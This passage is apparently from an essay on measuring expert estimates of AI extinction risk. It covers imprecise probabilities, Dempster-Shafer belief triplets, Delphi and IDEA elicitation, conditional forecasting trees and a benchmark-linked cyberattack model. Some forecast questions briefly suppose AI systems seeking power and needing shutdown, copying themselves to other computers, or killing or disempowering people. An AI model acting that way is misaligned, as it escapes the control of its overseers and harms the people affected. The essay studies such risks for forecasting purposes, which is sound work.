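A single number can also make ignorance look like an opinion. Suppose an expert has no idea how likely some disaster is, so she treats every order of magnitude between one in ten billion and one as equally probable. Half of her probability is then below one in 100,000, yet her overall chance of disaster comes out at 4.3%, about nine tenths of which comes from the range between 10% and 100%. A newspaper could report that she puts the risk at 4%, close to the median in some surveys of AI researchers. If her range had started at one in a hundred billion billion, her figure would have been 2.2%. According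 to a defender of precise probabilities, her mistake is to pretend that she is equally open to every order of magnitude. A defender of ranges would blame the demand for a precise probability, which forced her to pretend.

*Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (Elga 2010) gives the best-known argument against stating probabilities as ranges. A stranger takes a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag. You might put the chance that toothpaste comes next at anywhere from 10% to 80%. Someone then offers you two bets, one right after the other, and you know in advance that both are coming. On bet A, you lose $10 if the next object is toothpaste and win $15 if it isn't. On bet B, you win $15 if it is toothpaste and lose $10 if it isn't.

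| Probability of toothpaste | Expected gain from A | Expected gain from B | Gain from taking both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | $12.50 | −$7.50 | $5 |
| 45% | $3.75 | $1.25 | $5 |
| 80% | −$5 | $10 | $5 |

Anyone with a precise probability will take at least one bet, since A is attractive below 60% and B is attractive above 40%. With a range of 10% to 80%, each bet looks good at one end and bad at the other, so it seems reasonable to decline A and then decline B. You then gain nothing, although taking both would have earned you a certain $5. A government could make the same mistake by rejecting a safety programme because the risk from AI might be small, and rejecting a medical AI programme because the risk might be large, even if adopting both would certainly be better than adopting neither.

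Elga considers several responses. You could bet as though your probability were the midpoint, 45%, but someone who objects to a credence of exactly 45% should also object to valuing a $100 ticket on toothpaste at exactly $45. You could narrow your range to 60–80% after declining A, so that B becomes attractive, but you learn nothing about what is in the bag by declining a bet. Or you could decline A with a plan to take B. Elga replies that once A is gone, B has the same payoffs as if A had never been offered, so if you care only about money, it is hard to see why you must take B in one case but not the other.

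Some philosophers accept that a rational person may decline both bets. Bradley and Steele (2014) reply in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that people with imprecise credences can make reasonable sequences of decisions. *Subjective Probabilities Need Not be Sharp* also rejects his conclusion. The simplest defence is that someone who knows both bets are coming should compare whole plans, and "decline both" is certainly worse than "take both". This seems like good practical advice, even if it leaves Elga's puzzle about the second bet unsolved.

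His argument is about perfectly rational people. An expert may give a range only because she doesn't know exactly what her credence is, as with Paul Christiano, whose answer might vary from day to day. Such a range is enough to make a decision if the best choice is the same at both ends.

Very wide ranges cause a different problem. If new evidence multiplies the odds of catastrophe by ten, a range of 1% to 50% becomes about 9% to 91%. But a range that includes every probability between 0 and 1 doesn't change, because for each probability in it, there is a lower one that the evidence raises to that value. Someone who expresses total ignorance this way can never learn from evidence. A useful range therefore has to exclude some possibilities at the start, and choosing its limits takes as much judgement as choosing a single number.

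### Belief, Plausibility and ignorance

Andrew Lohn of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, wants experts to divide their uncertainty differently. His May 2026 brief, *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, distinguishes randomness, such as which side of a die will land face up, from ignorance, such as what is engraved on the sides. He thinks our uncertainty about AI is mostly ignorance, and that probability describes it badly.

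You have seen three sides of a six-sided die. One has a star and two are blank. Lohn gives three answers about the next roll:

- Belief in a star is 1/6, or 17%, because you know of one side with a star.
- Plausibility is 4/6, or 67%, because only two sides are certainly blank.
- The probability is 1/3, or 33%, if you assume that the unseen sides resemble the ones you have seen.

Belief and Plausibility come from Dempster–Shafer theory, which the statisticians Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed in the 1960s and 1970s. For AI, an expert would give three numbers that add up to 1: her certainty of catastrophe (C), her certainty of no catastrophe (N) and her ignorance (I). Belief is C, and Plausibility is 1 − N. For the die, [C, N, I] is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6].

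A triplet can express the difference Keynes had in mind. Someone with strong but conflicting evidence might give [0.5, 0.5, 0], and someone with almost none might give [0.01, 0.01, 0.98]. If they had to give a single probability, both might say 50%.

Lohn uses triplets to reinterpret the 2023 collaboration, in which the median sceptic put the risk at 0.001 and the median concerned participant at 0.25. The sceptics' triplet could be [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and the concerned group's [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998]. Both groups would then have the same Belief in catastrophe, 0.0005, but would disagree about how much evidence they had against it. Plausibility would be about 0.50 for the sceptics and nearly 1 for the concerned group.

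Lohn presents this only as a mathematical possibility and acknowledges that the participants' stated reasons suggest different Beliefs. His example still shows that we cannot tell from two probabilities whether people disagree about the case for catastrophe, the case against it or how much they don't know.

But the example depends on how he converts triplets into probabilities. His formula, C/(C + N), leaves out ignorance and assumes that the unknown part resembles the known part. That assumption is natural for the die, but for the concerned group it means extrapolating from 0.2% of the evidence to all of it. If they moved 0.1 percentage points from ignorance to certainty of catastrophe, their probability would rise from 25% to 50%.

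Another simple rule divides ignorance evenly between the two outcomes, so the probability is C + I/2. The sceptics' triplet then gives 25%, which was the concerned group's original figure, and the concerned group's triplet gives 50%. Although neither group has changed its mind, the difference between them has shrunk from 250-fold to twofold.

The formula gives an even stranger result for one of Lohn's suggested readings of an expert who says 20%. An analyst might assume that she is 20% certain of catastrophe and ignorant about the rest, which makes her triplet [0.2, 0, 0.8]. By the formula, her probability is 0.2/0.2, or 100%, and dividing her ignorance evenly gives 60%, but she said 20%. Lohn might answer that she was reporting Belief, not probability, and that analysts should ask for the triplet directly. That would avoid the error, but an official comparing a risk of [0.2, 0, 0.8] with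 the cost of preventing it would still have to decide how much weight to give the 0.8.

Plausibility can mislead because it is high for anything that nobody has found evidence against, including disasters that nobody has investigated. Lohn notes that "alarmingly large plausibility numbers" might motivate more aggressive policies on AI. The same reasoning would also support more aggressive policies on every other danger that people know almost nothing about.

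### Combining two experts

Dempster–Shafer theory also has rules for combining evidence from different sources. In one of Lohn's examples, Mrs Peacock, who is 80% reliable, accuses Colonel Mustard of a murder, and Miss Scarlett, who is 75% reliable, accuses Professor Plum. There is a 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.20 chance that only Mrs Peacock is reliable, in which case Mustard did it, and a 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.15 chance that only Miss Scarlett is, in which case Plum did it. There is a 0.05 chance that neither is reliable, in which case we have learned nothing. The remaining 0.60 is assigned to both being reliable, which is impossible because they contradict each other.

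Dempster's rule discards the 0.60 assigned to the impossible outcome and divides the rest by 0.40. Belief in Mustard's guilt becomes 0.50 and in Plum's 0.375, with 0.125 left as ignorance. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance, so the beliefs stay at 0.20 and 0.15, and ignorance rises to 0.65. Dempster's rule suits someone who trusts the witnesses' reliability ratings, while Yager's suits someone who takes the contradiction as a sign that something is wrong with the evidence. However, the ignorance figure under Yager's rule doesn't distinguish missing evidence from conflicting evidence.

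Lohn applies both rules to two experts who are 15% and 20% confident of an AI catastrophe. The result depends mostly on what an analyst does with the other 85% and 80%:

| Where the remainder goes | Belief, Plausibility (Dempster) | Belief, Plausibility (Yager) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All to ignorance | 0.32, 1 | 0.32, 1 |
| All to certainty of no catastrophe | 0.042, 0.042 | 0.03, 0.32 |
| To no catastrophe, but each expert is only 30% reliable | 0.078, 0.58 | 0.076, 0.59 |

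In the top row, neither expert has any evidence against catastrophe, so combined ignorance is 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68, and Belief is the remaining 0.32. This calculation assumes that the experts have independent evidence. Ten independent experts, each 20% certain, would produce a Belief of 0.89. If all ten got their certainty from the same persuasive essay, their combined evidence would be no stronger than one expert's. Experts on AI risk share too much evidence to be safely treated as independent.

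Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling for experts who interpret the same evidence differently. This method takes a geometric average of their triplets. In the top row, it would give a Belief of about 0.17 instead of 0.32. When there is no ignorance, logarithmic pooling is the same as taking the geometric mean of the experts' odds.

The middle row contains a less obvious assumption. Dempster's rule turns 15% and 20% into 4.2% because it multiplies the experts' odds when neither triplet includes any ignorance. This is correct if both experts started from even odds and each independently found evidence against catastrophe. But if they both started at 1% and independently found evidence that raised them to 15% and 20%, Bayes' rule would put the combined probability at about 81%. Triplets with no ignorance don't record where the experts started, so an analyst who has only the triplets cannot tell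 whether the experts' evidence makes catastrophe more or less likely.

Dempster's rule can also go badly wrong when experts almost completely disagree. The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh imagined two doctors examining the same patient. One is 99% sure of meningitis and gives a brain tumour 1%. The other is 99% sure of concussion and also gives a tumour 1%. A tumour is the only diagnosis both consider possible, so the rule makes it certain, although each doctor thought it very unlikely. Yager's rule assigns 0.01% to a tumour and the rest to ignorance, which is more sensible but gives the patient almost no information.

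Lohn concedes that different rules can give "strange and varied outcomes", which he calls an important shortcoming. He also concedes that Belief and Plausibility are, like probabilities, attempts to quantify the unknowable, and that policymakers should be equally sceptical of them. His main aim is clearer communication, and he accepts that probability may turn out to be the best tool. He asks policymakers to keep requesting the probability, but also to ask how strong the evidence for catastrophe is and how strong the evidence against it is. These two questions are useful even to someone who never calculates with the answers.

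### Whether people can report their ignorance

Lohn suggests that triplets may be less accurate than probabilities because analysts have had more practice with probability. He also suggests they may be more accurate, because it may be easier to judge how reliable a source is than whether its claim is true, as a jury may find with a witness.

People can at least tell different kinds of ignorance apart. In a second experiment by Friedman and Zeckhauser, 1,000 people recruited online estimated the chances of political events and rated all three kinds of confidence in each estimate. They gave the same rating on all three scales only 17% of the time, and the differences followed a pattern. For Hillary Clinton's chance of winning the 2016 election, for example, they tended to report plenty of reliable evidence and little chance of changing their minds, but more room than usual for reasonable disagreement.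 The experiment didn't test whether people who claimed better evidence had it.

Professionals may be no better at stating how much they do not know. *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) describes a dispute among scholars about national security officials. Political psychologists often say that these officials are too certain of their judgements, while others say that they are not certain enough, because their profession discourages analysts from taking risks.

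Ranges are harder to score than single probabilities. *Scoring Imprecise Credences* (Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler, 2016) builds on a theorem that no strictly proper scoring rule exists for imprecise probabilities. No method of grading ranges can therefore guarantee that people do best by reporting exactly the range they believe. Roughly, a rule that is lenient on wide ranges encourages people to say "0 to 100%", while one that penalizes width encourages them to claim more knowledge than they have.

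Resilience is easier to check because researchers don't have to wait for a catastrophe. They could ask experts how far they expect their estimates to move over the next year, then ask for the estimates again a year later. Karin expects an average move of about 13 percentage points, and Jonas expects none. If people like Karin did not move further than people like Jonas, reports of ignorance like hers would be of little use. The 2023 collaboration gives some reason for pessimism, since the concerned participants often misjudged what would change their minds.

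Triplets need other tests. Researchers could ask experts for a triplet twice, a few weeks apart, without showing them their first answer. If the ignorance figure varied more between the two answers than a simple probability did, asking for it would have added noise. Researchers could also choose questions about AI that will have answers within a year, give one group of readers the experts' probabilities and another group the experts' triplets, and see which group decides better when to bet and when to pay for more information.

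Lohn knows of nobody who has tried applying Belief and Plausibility to AI risk yet. The sceptics and the concerned participants would be a good place to start. If their triplets resembled his example, with equal Belief but very different ignorance, they could stop arguing about the case for catastrophe and compare what each side thinks it knows about the case against it.

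## Procedures that collect estimates and reasons together

Ecologists, engineers and health officials often need a number for which they have no data, such as how quickly a parasite will spread through oyster beds. They have developed several procedures for collecting experts' estimates together with their reasons. Researchers have tested these procedures on questions whose answers later became known. Nobody can test them this way on human extinction, but some of their benefits don't depend on ever learning the answer.

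### Anonymous estimates in rounds

In a Delphi study, a facilitator sends a question to a group of experts, who answer separately and give their reasons. The facilitator sends everyone a summary of the answers and reasons, without names, and the experts can then revise their estimates. After a few rounds, the facilitator usually reports the median. Because the experts don't know who said what, a junior expert can contradict a famous one, and people can change their minds without embarrassment.

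Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed laboratory tests of the Delphi method, which the American research institute RAND developed in the 1950s and 1960s. In 16 comparisons with a simple average of separate estimates, Delphi was more accurate 12 times, less accurate twice and equally accurate twice. A common explanation is that people who know more keep their estimates while the others move towards them. This gives little reason to expect similar gains when estimating the risk of extinction, since the people who keep their estimates may know no more than the rest. Delphi's anonymity would still protect people from the social pressure that critics of p(doom) complain about.

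The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate) is a newer version of Delphi. Experts investigate a question, answer it privately, discuss the anonymous results with a facilitator and then answer privately again. The facilitator averages the final answers. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* used IDEA to score emerging issues in biological engineering. It explains that the discussion is meant to settle what the words mean and share information, not to produce agreement.

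For each quantity, an expert gives the lowest and highest plausible values and a best guess, then says how confident she is that the truth lies between those limits. Suppose her best guess is 10, her limits are 6 and 20, and she is 60% confident. The facilitator converts this to an 80% interval by multiplying each limit's distance from the best guess by 80/60, which gives about 4.7 to 23.3. Experts tend to give intervals that are too narrow, and this format only partly corrects this. In the study quoted in *How To Survey Confidence*, 80% intervals produced this way contained the truth 68.1% of the time.

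Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, tested the whole procedure on 14 questions about the Great Barrier Reef, 13 of which they could later check. They randomly assigned 76 participants to eight groups, and 58 stayed for the second round. The median group's 80% intervals contained the truth for 69% of the questions in the first round and 77% in the second, an improvement of one question out of 13. The groups' best guesses were also more accurate than those of the typical individual. Years of experience did not predict who would do well, and combining all 58 people's estimates worked no better than combining those of a typical group of five to nine. Every group took part in the discussion, so the improvement may have come from answering twice rather than from the discussion.

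The clearest benefit was that people discovered they had misread a question. One participant estimated 60 coral-eating starfish per survey tow on a reef, then corrected this to 0.6 during the discussion. The survey found 0.14. Discussion could expose a misunderstanding about "doom" in the same way, even if nobody ever learns the true risk.

IDEA's intervals are harder to apply to extinction. The number of starfish can lie between two limits, but extinction either happens or doesn't, so it is unclear what "truth" a range of 2% to 30% should contain. The conversion also works badly for small probabilities. If an expert's best guess is 10% and she has 50% confidence in a range of 2% to 30%, her 80% interval runs from −2.8% to 42%. Hemming and colleagues cut off impossible values, but the lower limit would then be 0%, which she might firmly reject.

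### Agreeing on an answer or weighting the experts

In the Sheffield framework, which the statisticians Tony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley developed, experts read the same summary of the evidence and privately describe their uncertainty about a quantity. They then meet, explain their differences and agree on a single probability distribution, which nobody has to adopt as their own belief. The facilitator asks them what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing the discussion. An expert who still expects a high value can therefore accept that such an observer would give some weight to colleagues' lower estimates.

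In 2021 Cameron Williams, Kevin Wilson and Nina Wilson compared three ways of combining experts' judgements for a clinical trial: the Sheffield framework, Cooke's method and a simple average. All three scored better than the individual experts, and the Sheffield framework did best. This is encouraging, but it comes from a single elicitation. Discussion need not make people overconfident. *Group elicitations yield more consistent, yet more uncertain experts in understanding risks* found that it made experts less certain when they assessed threats to bays in New Zealand.

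The framework would probably work poorly for questions about extinction. The sceptics in the 2023 adversarial collaboration would say that an impartial observer distrusts long, untested arguments, while the concerned participants would say that she takes them seriously, so asking about the observer would repeat their disagreement about which reasoning to trust. The framework might still help people who reason in the same way but have read different evidence.

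Roger Cooke's method avoids the need for agreement by giving some experts more weight than others. Besides the target questions, whose answers nobody knows yet, experts answer calibration questions, whose answers the organisers know or will soon learn. For each question, an expert gives three values, which she thinks the true value has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. Over 20 calibration questions, the true value should fall below a well-calibrated expert's lowest value about once and above her highest about once. An expert for whom each happens six times is badly overconfident and will get a weight close to zero. Among well-calibrated experts, those who give narrower ranges get more weight.

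*Co‐designing and building an expert‐elicited non‐parametric Bayesian network model* describes a project on an oyster parasite that combined calibration questions with the IDEA protocol. Two specialists helped write the 15 calibration questions, so they could not join the 18 experts who answered them.

In 2017 Abigail Colson and Cooke tested the method on 33 professional studies. They calculated the weights from 80% of each study's calibration questions and tested them on the rest. The weighted answers did better than a simple average in 26 studies on an index that rewards both calibration and narrow ranges, but the simple average did better on calibration alone.

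Calibration questions about AI would be easy to write, for example about next year's test scores. But participants' accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was almost uncorrelated with their estimates of risk by 2100, so weighting them by accuracy would not have reliably favoured high or low estimates. Weighting could still have changed the combined estimate a great deal, because Cooke's method often gives a few people nearly all the weight, and chance would have determined whether those people thought extinction likely or unlikely.

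It is also hard to say which procedure is best. *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* reports that, for almost every choice an organiser has to make, the usual recommendations have little empirical support.

### Topics without experts

No procedure helps much if the people answering know nothing relevant. Granger Morgan, a specialist in engineering and public policy, has run many elicitations on climate change and energy. In *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making* (2014), he calls expert judgement a valuable addition to other evidence, but distinguishes topics on which experts know enough to make informed predictions from topics on which nobody does. He also discusses overconfidence, the choice of experts and the inadequacy of words such as "likely" on their own, and describes developing the questions through repeated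 testing. In *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, he warns against treating elicitation as a low-cost alternative to the needed science.

A survey that asks AI researchers in passing for a p(doom) meets few of these standards, since much of the argument for doom lies outside their field. Morgan's distinction suggests asking them about the parts of the argument they know, and about events close enough for their knowledge to be useful.

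### Conditional trees

The Forecasting Research Institute's conditional trees connect extinction to nearer events. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Interviewers first asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. They then asked for events that had at least a 10% chance of happening by an earlier date, often 2030, and that would greatly raise this estimate. The participant chose the best event and estimated the risk of extinction if it happened. Assuming that event had happened, the participant usually repeated the exercise for two later dates, which produced a chain of increasingly worrying signs.

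The researchers turned these ideas into 75 precisely worded questions. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each. The researchers then chose 13 questions for closer study, based on the superforecasters' estimates and on rankings by colleagues who knew the concerned experts' views. The superforecasters spent about 20 minutes on each of these questions, and 11 concerned experts answered random selections of them.

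The researchers ranked events by their value of information. This is how much a person expects to improve their logarithmic score on the extinction question by learning whether the event happens. A person who believes a probability p expects a logarithmic penalty, or entropy, of

H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

The value of information is the current entropy minus the average entropy after the answer is known. Dividing this value by the current entropy expresses it as a percentage of the maximum, which is the value of learning whether extinction will happen.

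An event that would double your estimate of the risk can still leave, on average, well over 90% of your uncertainty in place. Suppose you put the risk at 10%, and an event with a 30% chance of happening would raise your estimate to 20%. If it doesn't happen, your estimate must fall to 5.7%, because 0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 5.7% = 10%. Your entropy is 0.325 now and would be 0.500 if the event happened and 0.219 if it didn't, which averages to 0.303. Learning whether the event happens therefore reduces your entropy by an average of 0.022, or 6.7% of the maximum possible reduction of 0.325. By the more familiar measure of variance, the event accounts for about 5% of your uncertainty: 0.3 × 0.10² + 0.7 × 0.043² is 0.0043, compared with a total variance of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09.

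A second measure, the value of discrimination, is how much two people should expect their disagreement to shrink once they know the answer. It can be negative. Suppose Lena puts the risk at 20% and Hugo at 1%, and both give some event a 50% chance. Lena would move to 35% if it happened and to 5% if it didn't, while Hugo would stay at 1%. Learning whether it happened is worth about 15% of Lena's maximum, but their expected disagreement grows by about 16% on the study's logarithmic scale. In percentage points, the average gap between them would not change.

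Here are the scores of some of the events, as average percentages of the maximum value of information:

| Event | Superforecasters | Concerned experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| By 2050, AI unintentionally kills over a million people and the response doesn't reduce the danger | 6.34% | Not asked |
| By 2030, AI systems stop many people from voting, travelling or using their money, for example | 3.55% | 1.26% |
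| By 2050, developers have to shut down an expensive AI system that seeks power | 1.59% | 3.00% |
| By 2070, AI investment is high, alignment looks very hard and politicians pay too little attention | 0.54% | 10.19% |
| By 2070, no AI system is both highly capable and apparently aligned | 0.37% | 14.71% |
| By 2030, AI buys over $1 million of goods or services a year on its own | 0.02% | 0.98% |

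The superforecasters learned most from events in which AI harmed people, while the experts learned most from whether researchers had made AI safe. McCaslin and colleagues call this weak evidence because only four to six experts answered each question, so one extreme answer could dominate an average. The early selection was unreliable. The experts ranked the event in the last row second among those for 2030, although McCaslin's team had drawn it at random from the questions that did badly in the first round.

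The superforecasters also rated ten popular questions about AI from two forecasting websites. Among questions due for an answer by 2030, those from the interviews were nine times as informative on average, a difference that chance would rarely produce. But the researchers had chosen most of their 13 questions for being informative, partly on the advice of the same eight superforecasters, and the websites' questions for being popular, so the comparison favoured the interviews. The result shows that popular questions are a poor guide to extinction risk, but not that interviews are the best way to find better ones.

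The scores also assume that people know how they would react to an event, and participants in the adversarial collaboration often didn't. McCaslin and colleagues suggest comparing the predicted changes with the actual ones in future research, as answers become known from 2030. Members of the public can forecast extinction and four informative events on Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024). Readers can also take another person's decomposition, fill in their own probabilities and see what they get, as *conditional forecasting as model parameterization* suggests.

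### One step of a cyberattack

Some researchers estimate harms smaller than extinction, one step at a time. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of cyberattack, from simple email fraud to espionage by a powerful state. Each model multiplies together the number of attackers, the attacks each attempts in a year, the chance that an attack succeeds and the damage it does. The chance of success is the product of the probabilities of completing each necessary step, such as getting into a network and then moving through it.

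Suppose 100 criminal groups each attack 20 firms a year, 5% of attacks succeed, and each success costs $500,000. The expected damage is $50 million a year. If AI raises the number of groups to 120, the attacks per group to 30, and the success rate to 8%, the damage rises to $144 million. Someone who disputes the total can say which of the three increases they doubt.

The researchers first estimated each quantity for a world in which AI gave attackers no significant help, using past attacks and reviews by specialists. They then linked the estimates to benchmarks, standard tests of AI ability. Cybench has 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws. For a model of ransomware attacks on small firms, the researchers asked nine cybersecurity experts how each quantity would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve a particular benchmark task. They repeated the question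 for progressively harder tasks. Following the IDEA protocol, the experts gave ranges and reasons, discussed them in an online workshop and then estimated again. An earlier pilot, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), had linked one benchmark to one quantity.

The full procedure is slow. For the ransomware model, each expert estimates ten quantities at five levels of AI ability, which makes 50 estimates in each of two rounds. The researchers therefore used a language model to simulate five experts for the other eight models. On the ransomware model, its probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. When the estimates were multiplied together, the increase in total risk could be more than ten times as large using the human experts' estimates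 as using the language model's.

In seven of the nine models, AI systems as capable as the best available in October 2025 increased the expected damage. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions. They hope publishing the figures will let other experts find the estimates they disagree with. The human experts disagreed much more about quantities than about probabilities, so better data on the number of attackers or the cost of an attack might improve the ransomware estimate more than another opinion about the total would.

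These estimates are much easier to test than a p(doom). Ransomware attacks are common, so researchers can use police and insurance records to check whether they are becoming more frequent or more costly. Researchers can also test a single step by comparing how often volunteers with and without an AI system break into a practice network. If one estimate is wrong, they can correct it and keep the others.

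The tests would not be conclusive. Attacks might rise for reasons unrelated to AI, and many victims don't report them. The benchmarks don't measure skill at deceiving employees, so experts had to extrapolate from success at technical tasks. Once AI systems can solve every task, the model can't distinguish a system that barely does so from a far more capable one. Still, these are ordinary measurement problems. A similar model of extinction could include steps that researchers can test, such as whether an AI system can copy itself to another computer, but there would be no past cases to check the last step against.

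### A specimen questionnaire

Someone who wants an expert's overall estimate could borrow from all of these procedures. The questionnaire below is for extinction, using the same definition as the conditional trees study:

| Item | Wording | Fault it addresses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Defined event | "How likely is it that the world's population falls below 5,000 before 2100, with AI as a direct cause? Answer as a percentage and as 1 in X." | People mean different events by "doom", and the format can change their answers enormously |
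| Inside view | "What would you say from your own reasoning alone, ignoring what others think?" | Averaging adjusted estimates counts some opinions twice |
| Range | "Between which two figures are you 80% confident that your first answer will lie a year from now?" | A single number hides how much the expert still expects to learn |
| Two conditional estimates | "How likely are the United States and China to have a working agreement limiting AI development by 2035? What would your first answer become if you learned that they had one? And that they had none?" | One overall figure hides how far the risk depends on what people do |
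| Main reasons | "Which two or three considerations affect your first answer most?" | People with the same number may expect different disasters and want opposite policies |
| One crux | "Which event with at least a 10% chance of happening by 2030 would change your first answer most? What would your answer become if it happened, and if it didn't?" | People can argue for weeks without identifying anything that would change their minds |

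Every question should also have space for comments and a box marked "outside my expertise". In *Policy relevant results from an expert elicitation on the health risks* of phthalates, chemicals used in plastics, experts complained that some questions were hard to interpret and left no room for explanation. In *Policy relevant Results from an Expert Elicitation on the Human Health Risks* of two flame retardants, experts could report "very low confidence" but wanted a separate way to say they didn't know.

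The interviewer asks how likely the agreement is because the conditional estimates can't be checked without that probability. In their guide for future interviewers, McCaslin and colleagues admit that they should have asked for it in their own interviews. Suppose an expert puts the overall risk at 20%, the chance of an agreement at 25%, and the risk at 4% with an agreement and 16% without one. The last three figures imply an overall risk of 13%, so she needs to revise at least one of her answers. The interviewer would have to ask a separate question to find out how much an agreement would itself reduce the risk.

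A group could complete the questionnaire privately, discuss the anonymous answers and complete it again, as in the IDEA protocol. The organisers should publish everyone's answers instead of only an average, so that readers can see which reasons go with which numbers. A podcast host with two minutes could ask for only the defined event and the crux.
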